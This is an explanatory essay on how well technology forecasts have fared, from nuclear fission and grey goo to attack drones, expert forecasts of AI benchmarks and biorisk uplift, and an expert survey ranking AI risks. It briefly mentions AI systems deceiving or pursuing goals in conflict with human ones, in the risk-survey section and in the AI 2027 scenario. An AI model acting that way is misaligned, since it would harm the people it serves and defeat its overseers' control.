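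Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way. The historian Alex Wellerstein examined Szilard's 1934 patent in a post on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog and found it confused. Its main example passed a reaction back and forth between carbon and beryllium using a double neutron, a particle nobody had observed. One of the reactions it proposed would have used energy rather than released it. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the scheme at the time. After chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, Szilard saw the implications quickly because he had already thought about chain reactions. The first chain reaction ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

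Rutherford may not have believed what he said. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reports the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. But Badash and colleagues found that he had earlier told a friend privately that he slept soundly because, if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old.

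The least excusable dismissals came in 1939, after the discovery of fission. The physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said 10%. Badash and colleagues found that most nuclear physicists that year expected any weapon to be built by the next generation, but the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945.

### Grey goo and radiologists

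In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If each assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, one would become 68 billion in ten hours, and in under two days they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler added that they would run out of raw material long before that. But he warned that tough replicators that fed on the natural world could reduce it to dust, a danger that became known as "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy brought this warning to a wide audience in *Wired* in 2000.

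The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build the first machine. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could, because its "fingers" would be too fat to work in so small a space and atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that living cells assemble molecules without fingers. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. They focused their practical advice on nanoparticles, which were already in sunscreens and might be toxic. A few weeks earlier Drexler and Chris Phoenix had published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators at all, and Drexler told *Nature* he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". Grey goo has stayed on the lowest step of readiness, argued in theory, for forty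 years.

Hinton's prediction was about a technology that already worked in the laboratory. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. By 2025, US regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. But the New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. American training programmes for diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places that year, according to the magazine Works in Progress.

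Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even the narrower claim doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and hospitals may order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. Specialist training in the United States takes at least five years, so a halt in 2016 would have begun to cut the supply of radiologists around 2021, while demand was still rising.

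### Small attack drones

In November 2017 Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released the short film "Slaughterbots" and showed it at United Nations talks in Geneva. In the film, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a three-gram explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of the drones then kill US senators from one party and students at universities. Russell says at the end that the drones only combine and shrink technologies that already exist.

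Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied the next month in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He accepted that small armed drones were a real threat but disputed the film's plot, which he argued depended on four conditions. Governments would have to mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody would have an effective defence, governments would fail to keep the weapons from terrorists, and the terrorists would be capable of large coordinated attacks. If these conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the probability of all four would be one in sixteen.

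Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered Scharre in the same magazine in January 2018. They wrote that armed forces were already developing such weapons, and that mass-produced arms tend to reach people who are not supposed to have them. They thought Scharre's point about coordination overlooked autonomy, since one person can launch a thousand drones as easily as ten if each drone finds its own target.

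The war in Ukraine has tested several of these claims. Both armies rely on first-person-view drones, which cost a few hundred dollars and carry a camera and an explosive. A pilot wearing video goggles flies each drone into its target. Ukraine's government said the country made more than two million drones in 2024. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute, estimated that tactical drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also estimated that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, partly because jamming cut the radio link to the pilot.

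Some drones now avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but jamming also pushed both sides towards autonomy. In some drones, the pilot selects a target and software steers the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Software that coordinates groups of drones has also reached the front. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used such software more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that a person still approved the strike.

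Whether a weapon has chosen human targets on its own is much harder to document. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been able to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had picked and killed anyone on their own.

The attack most like a film came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian airbases and destroyed or damaged long-range bombers. It showed that cheap drones can do great damage deep inside a well-defended country. But a state agency spent a year and a half preparing the attack, and President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, so this was not a case of one person launching a swarm.

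Armed groups have been able to use commercial drones as weapons without stealing military ones. Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican cartels and Colombian guerrillas have since armed commercial models. By the end of 2025, none of them had carried out a massacre on the scale of the one in the film.

| Prediction | Made by | Record to the end of 2025 |
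|---|---|---|
| States will mass-produce small lethal drones | Russell and colleagues | Held |
| States will not use them as weapons of mass destruction | Scharre | Held so far |
| Defences will blunt them | Scharre | Partly held: many drones miss, but new designs defeat jamming |
| Armed groups will get them | Russell and colleagues | Held, mainly through commercial parts |
| Terrorists will struggle to mount large coordinated attacks | Scharre | Held so far |
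| A few people will launch huge swarms that choose their own victims | Russell and colleagues | Not yet |

Neither side paid much attention to the danger of small drones flown by people. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city of Kherson, and called the killings crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims on camera. The image of small drones hunting individual civilians had made "Slaughterbots" look like science fiction, but human operators were by then regularly carrying out such attacks there.

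On the readiness scale, piloted attack drones are routine, and skilled units use automatic guidance in the field. A swarm that picks out thousands of people by their faces still exists only as parts that work separately. Someone who called the whole film impossible in 2017 would have been badly wrong about most of those parts, but the massacres it showed had not happened by 2025.

### Why chosen cases cannot give a rate

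Suppose experts have declared 1,000 inventions impossible. Whether they were wrong about 20 of them or 500, an author could find four vivid mistakes to write about, and the stories would read much the same. The cases above show how such mistakes happen. They include two mistaken dismissals and two mistaken promises because that makes a useful comparison, so the even split is not evidence of how common each kind is.

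Ideas that proved right are also more likely to be remembered. If fission had not been discovered, Szilard's patent would be one of thousands of unworkable schemes that nobody rereads. Lucky guesses are remembered for the same reason. The American Nuclear Society points out that Wells's 1914 novel gave 1933 as the year a scientist would learn to release atomic energy. We remember that date because it matched the year Szilard had his idea.

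A record of striking successes can even be a bad sign. Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020) describes Jerker Denrell's study of interest-rate and inflation forecasts. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events (six) had the worst overall accuracy, with an average error of 41.5%, against 17.4% for the others. Forecasters who often predict extremes will catch more of the extremes that happen, but the rest of their forecasts will be less accurate.

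### Scoring three science-fiction writers

A fairer method is to choose the forecasters before looking at their results and then score all their predictions. Holden Karnofsky reported such an attempt in 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He was then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right.

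Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Its staff and contractors extracted the predictions and marked each as right, wrong, or unclear (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions with a time span of at least 30 years. The last column shows the score with unclear predictions counted as wrong.

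| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, unclear cases left out | Share right, unclear cases counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov did well on difficult predictions. In 1964 he correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one of his 17 resolved difficult predictions right. Asimov got five out of six right on the strictest test, which counts only difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, but six predictions are too few to tell us much.

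In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, written for Arb, Leech (2022) concluded that the three novelists "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky argued that if novelists writing off the cuff could get nearly half their predictions right, AI forecasts based on surveys and thousands of hours of research deserve to be taken seriously, though he admitted that there is no clear standard for a good score.

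The software engineer Dan Luu objected to Karnofsky's percentages because they leave out near misses, which Luu thinks should count as misses. Arb grouped near misses with ambiguous cases, and the percentages leave out both, so the scores Luu would accept on this point lie somewhere between the last two columns. Counting near misses as misses would lower Asimov's score by up to nine points but leave all three writers well above zero.

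Luu's complaint about vagueness is more damaging. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a passage saying that computers "may well" foster human creativity, which could hardly turn out false. It gave the same mark to a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Luu would not have scored either passage. Nobody can work out from the totals how far the rates would fall if such cases were corrected, because each prediction would have to be checked again.

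When Luu himself scored other futurists from a Wikipedia list, he got far lower figures. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has claimed 86% accuracy, scored 7%, and no one with enough precise predictions to score did better than 10%. Luu reads predictions strictly and warns that his scores are not directly comparable with more lenient ones, so these numbers don't show that Asimov was six times as good as Kurzweil. Scores also depend on how hard the predictions are. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. In a quick look, Luu didn't find that pessimists do any better than optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened a 1968 book by predicting famines that would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

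For the dispute about AI, the biggest gap in these scores is that they mostly measure how often three writers were right when they said something would happen. To find out how often people are wrong when they say something won't happen, we would need a fair sample of dismissals, which Clarke's law lacked. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were dismissals, such as that there would be no time travel, but Karnofsky thought them too obvious to be impressive.

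Luu also rejects drawing conclusions about modern AI forecasts from novelists' predictions. In his experience, good predictors know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes, and putting a probability on a guess does not make up for failing to do either. His example is a model of AI timelines that Karnofsky relied on. Its probability of AI transforming the world ranges from 34% if computing stops getting cheaper after 2025 to 88% if computing power becomes free and unlimited, and Luu says the expected fall in price came "out of thin air". If he is right, most of the thousands of hours of research behind the model went into the parts that matter least.

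## How expert forecasts of AI compare with what happened

Many forecasts of AI state a date and a probability, unlike most of the novelists' predictions. Since 2016 several groups have collected such forecasts from AI researchers, biologists and superforecasters (generalists chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Many of those dates have passed, so we can check whether experts expect AI capabilities to arrive later than they do.

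### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. The scorer writes 1 for an event that happened or 0 for one that didn't, subtracts the forecast probability, and squares the difference. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1.

In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) gives an error of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. If no system had reached gold, both errors would have been below 0.01.

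One bad score proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Scorers therefore average over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random gets about 0.33. But when events are rare, a forecaster can score well without skill. If one event in twenty happens, always answering 0% gets 0.05. A Brier score is therefore informative only when compared with the score a simple rule would get on the same questions.

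### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers who had published at leading conferences. The team asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year. Grace's team noted in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that the experts expected many of the tasks to be feasible within a decade, so the outcomes would provide evidence of how reliable the experts were.

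Levermore (2023), writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the list in February 2023. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the experts had expected about 9. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected them 1.5 times sooner. On this evidence, researchers in 2016 did not expect AI to progress more slowly than it did.

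The experts were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Nine out of 32 is 28%, and a forecaster who gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Their score is partly a result of Levermore's method, because he usually rounded forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%. For example, the experts gave the school essay a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within seven, so he counted it as 10% when he scored the forecasts at five and a half years. When he shuffled the experts' dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the dates contained some information. AI had moved faster than the experts expected at writing and coding, and slower at games and robotics.

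The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), also found the 2016 forecasts impressively accurate, but the second survey raised doubts for him. In the summer of 2022, Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group of about 740 researchers. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had done nine of the tasks earlier than the new median forecasts and none later. The experts had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

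The absence of late results proves nothing, because the earliest median forecast for any task was 2024 and any task done by mid-2023 had to be early. The size of the errors is better evidence. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey ended and, according to the judges Alexander relied on, could do five new tasks on the list. The experts had expected those five to take between four and ten years. But one product did all five, so they are closer to a single forecasting error than to five independent ones.

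The researchers surveyed in 2022 were also wrong about what AI could already do. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the survey kept its poker question to match the earlier survey. The median answer was that AI would be good enough at poker in 2027. Many of the researchers worked on narrow problems such as computer vision or robot arms, and Alexander suspects they had never thought hard about most of the questions.

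He thinks the respondents may have picked a number of years that sounded right for the difficulty of the task. If people tend to say "about six years" for a moderately hard problem, they will say it in both 2016 and 2022. If the problem were solved in 2023, the 2016 group would look prescient and the 2022 group foolish, though both had reasoned in the same way. Forecasts based on a fixed date would not have changed between the surveys, while those based on a fixed number of years would have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

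The wording of the questions mattered even more. In 2016 the researchers gave 2061 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace's team asked the nearly identical question of when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the answer was 2138. Because the change in wording moved the forecast by 77 years, these dates are weak evidence about whether experts underestimate the pace of AI progress.

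### Test scores that came sooner than expected

Superforecasters are used to questions of this kind, so they might be expected to do better. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

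Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
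| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the chance assigned to a result at least as good as the real one, an unbiased forecaster's figures would average around 50%. Both groups averaged well below that, and the superforecasters were further below. But the four results depend on the same technology over the same three years, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four.

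Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in a separate series of contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), scores on tests such as MATH were at the far upper end of what AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, came closest.

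Metaculus users have a less clear record elsewhere. A review published by Open Philanthropy found no sign that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI generally overestimated or underestimated progress. Their forecasts narrowly beat chance. From this tournament alone, AI progress seems hard to predict, with no clear direction in which to adjust the forecasts.

The participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The participants might have erred in opposite directions because somebody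 has to finance and build such machines before they capture anything, while an AI laboratory can raise a test score by releasing a new model.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The organisers think this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

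### Two biology forecasts that missed in opposite directions

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of them expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

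The experts had estimated that this milestone would raise the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives this estimate as the reason the researchers went on to compare AI with the virologists. The experts' mistake about the date therefore affected their view of the danger, because they had treated something AI could do within months of the survey as a hypothetical that was years away.

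However, the first results from questions about when AI will do something will make expert forecasts seem too late more often than they are. A forecast is proved too late as soon as AI does the task before the predicted date, but it can be proved too early only once that date has passed. If o3 had failed the virology test, for example, we couldn't yet tell whether a forecast of 2032 was too early or too late. The olympiad question has the same bias. This bias doesn't excuse forecasts that missed by five years or more.

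The second forecast was about what people can do with AI's help. In the summer of 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 forecasters expected before they saw the results. The table shows their median forecast for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

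| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts were higher than the observed success rates for both groups of novices, and the gap was much larger for those with AI. However, there were few successes, so the underlying rates are uncertain. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, counted 4 successes among 77 people with AI and 5 among 76 with the internet but no AI. For the AI group, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 13%, which rules out both the overall forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' 16%. The 12% forecast for the internet group could still be right, since 5 out of 76 is compatible with a rate of up to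 about 15%.

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish, and they may also have been wrong about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. They expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, making success 2.25 times as likely. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is too small to rule out the forecast. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

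Some of their error had nothing to do with AI. The virologists thought that 30% of beginners would succeed using only the internet, more than four times the real share. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how long it took them to learn it. The superforecasters had no such experience and came closest. However, Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

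The forecasters may also have over-corrected for experts' earlier underestimates of AI in biology. o3's virology result was already known when Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, and any forecaster who had just learned of those underestimates had a reason to aim higher. After they saw the trial's results, the forecasters cut their predictions sharply and expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. They may have cut too far, because a trial of the same size could easily produce 3% or 11% by luck when the true rate is 7%.

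### Forecasts for 2025

Most of these forecasters had no special enthusiasm for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored the predictions of a more enthusiastic group, 421 people who had filled in an online survey about what AI would do by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be able to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. About three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

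| What they forecast | When they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
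| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts of test scores were far better than those from 2022, but they had to look only a year ahead. They also had some luck on FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the news were well below the final result and those made after it were somewhat above, so the errors offset each other and the median was nearly perfect. On Cybench, some respondents seem to have ignored the existing trend, and others assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

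The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. For the tests, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, compared with only 58% for revenue.

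Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is about what a person would get by answering 50% each time.

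The weapons rating is hard to compare with the novice trial. To reach "high" under the survey's rules, a model had to help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's models met the second condition, and compares the forecasters' error with an earlier finding that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. If that refers to the virology study, the comparison is loose, because the study measured AI's answers on a written test. Forecasters overestimated the uplift that Active Site measured in a laboratory. Whether people overrate or underrate AI's help with biology depends on whether that help is measured by a company's judgement, a test or the number of experiments completed.

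In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. It had predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but the company took longer than predicted to reach a valuation of $500 billion.

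The 65% figure depends on choices the graders made. They averaged categories of prediction, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew on schedule according to their model, but at only 66% of the speed shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

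They also judged that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because they had come to think that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario. They had overestimated the starting point, the opposite of the mistake the researchers of 2022 made with poker.

### Do experts underrate test scores and overrate practical effects?

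These results suggest that experts underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will do in practice. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who similarly thinks models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as pessimists predict.

The evidence for the first half is fairly good. The tournament, the virology study, the 2025 survey and *AI 2027* cover ten tests. Forecasts were too low on seven of them, about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Steinhardt's contests add support, but forecasts in the 2016 survey and the Metaculus tournament did not tend to be too low. The ten results are not independent, because many of the same models took several of the tests. The misses were also largest in forecasts made before ChatGPT came out. Experts may have learned from those misses, but the 2025 forecasters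 were also predicting over a shorter period and were keener on AI to begin with, so we can't tell whether they did.

There is much less evidence for the second half. Only two of the forecasts that ran too high concern how much AI helps people do something: the novice trial and the speed of AI research in *AI 2027*. The trial had only nine successes, and the figures for research speed are the forecasters' own estimates. Public concern and OpenAI's valuation also fell short of forecasts, but they reflect what voters and investors think of AI. Revenue goes against the pattern, because customers spent about twice what even enthusiasts expected. It grew nearly fivefold in twelve months, which would be strange if the tools didn't help customers much, although customers might pay for such tools for a year or two.

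The biology forecasts come closest to a direct comparison. The same institute questioned similar kinds of people about the same field, and their forecasts were too low for the written test and too high for the laboratory work. This is only one pair of results, and over-correction could explain part of the overestimate for the laboratory work.

A test score counts as a laboratory result on the readiness scale, and AI has repeatedly reached that step earlier than experts predicted. The forecasts scored so far don't show that AI also reaches use in the field earlier than predicted, and the novice trial gives reason not to assume that such use quickly follows a good score.

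### Short-term accuracy and views on extinction

The organisers of the 2022 tournament found no statistically significant link between participants' forecasting accuracy and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Such a link could have helped other people decide whose estimate of extinction risk to use. The organisers divided the participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' views, and the correlations were all close to zero. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so this was a weak test of whether skill at forecasting AI in particular goes with any view of its dangers.

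In the 2025 survey, which was almost entirely about AI, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast AI test scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Some people with long timelines expect test scores to rise just as fast but think the scores mean less, so the results can't distinguish them from people with short timelines.

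Before they knew the results of the novice trial, the 15 forecasters who predicted them most accurately gave a median chance of 0.18% to a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all 77 forecasters. But the middle half of those 15 estimates ranged from 0.01% to more than 0.7%, and the forecasts were about an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, which is far less severe than extinction.

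Even with a much longer record, Brier scores would be little help in comparing forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance within ten years, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen. Their scores differ by about 0.0001. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' scores on the olympiad question alone was more than a thousand times larger, so a tenfold disagreement about catastrophe would be too small to notice among ordinary errors on other questions.

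The next tournament questions have answers due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Like the olympiad, it will test their views of how fast AI improves, and someone who gets it right could still be wrong about whether people can control the resulting AI.

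## Which AI risks experts and the public rate highest

Nobody can yet check how accurate forecasts of AI catastrophes are, so governments and journalists often turn to surveys in which specialists rate the dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is an unusually detailed survey that reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks. The research team came mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland.

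### Three rounds, 24 risks and two scenarios

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone and anonymously over repeated rounds. After each round, they see how the others answered and why, and may change their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous name, and the written reasons help anyone who misread a question. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three.

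For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further precautions aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

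These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
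| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

The last figure in the bottom row comes from PPC Land, a trade publication. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception, hacking and weapon design, whether through misuse, an accident or an AI system pursuing its own goals. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

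At the other end of the list, experts gave six risks less than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI and trusting it in a medical emergency, ranked 20th by severity. Experts also gave low ratings to the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale had no category for harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues therefore left those ratings out of their charts and warned against taking them to mean that the subject is unimportant. One expert thought a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years, because it would also take something like a widespread collapse of institutions. But even with mitigations, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk.

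The order of the top five means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected harm. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm (level 3), and another is equally likely to cause negligible harm (level 1) or a catastrophe (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 3. But substantial harm means at most 99 deaths and a catastrophe means more than a million, so the second risk's expected death toll is more than 500,000.

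Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe is more informative, and false information would then drop out of the top five. Experts put that chance at about 17% for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and PPC Land reports 17% for environmental harm and 14% for governance failure. These comparisons are rough, because different experts rated different risks. The environmental figure comes from the smallest group, the 34 people who claimed expertise in that risk.

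When all the experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 22.1% disinformation. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%, so even the most popular choice got only about twice that share.

### Why eighteen 10% risks do not make a catastrophe near-certain

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If the 18 were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% likely (1 − 0.9^18). Using the higher figures given above for eight of the risks raises this to 92%.

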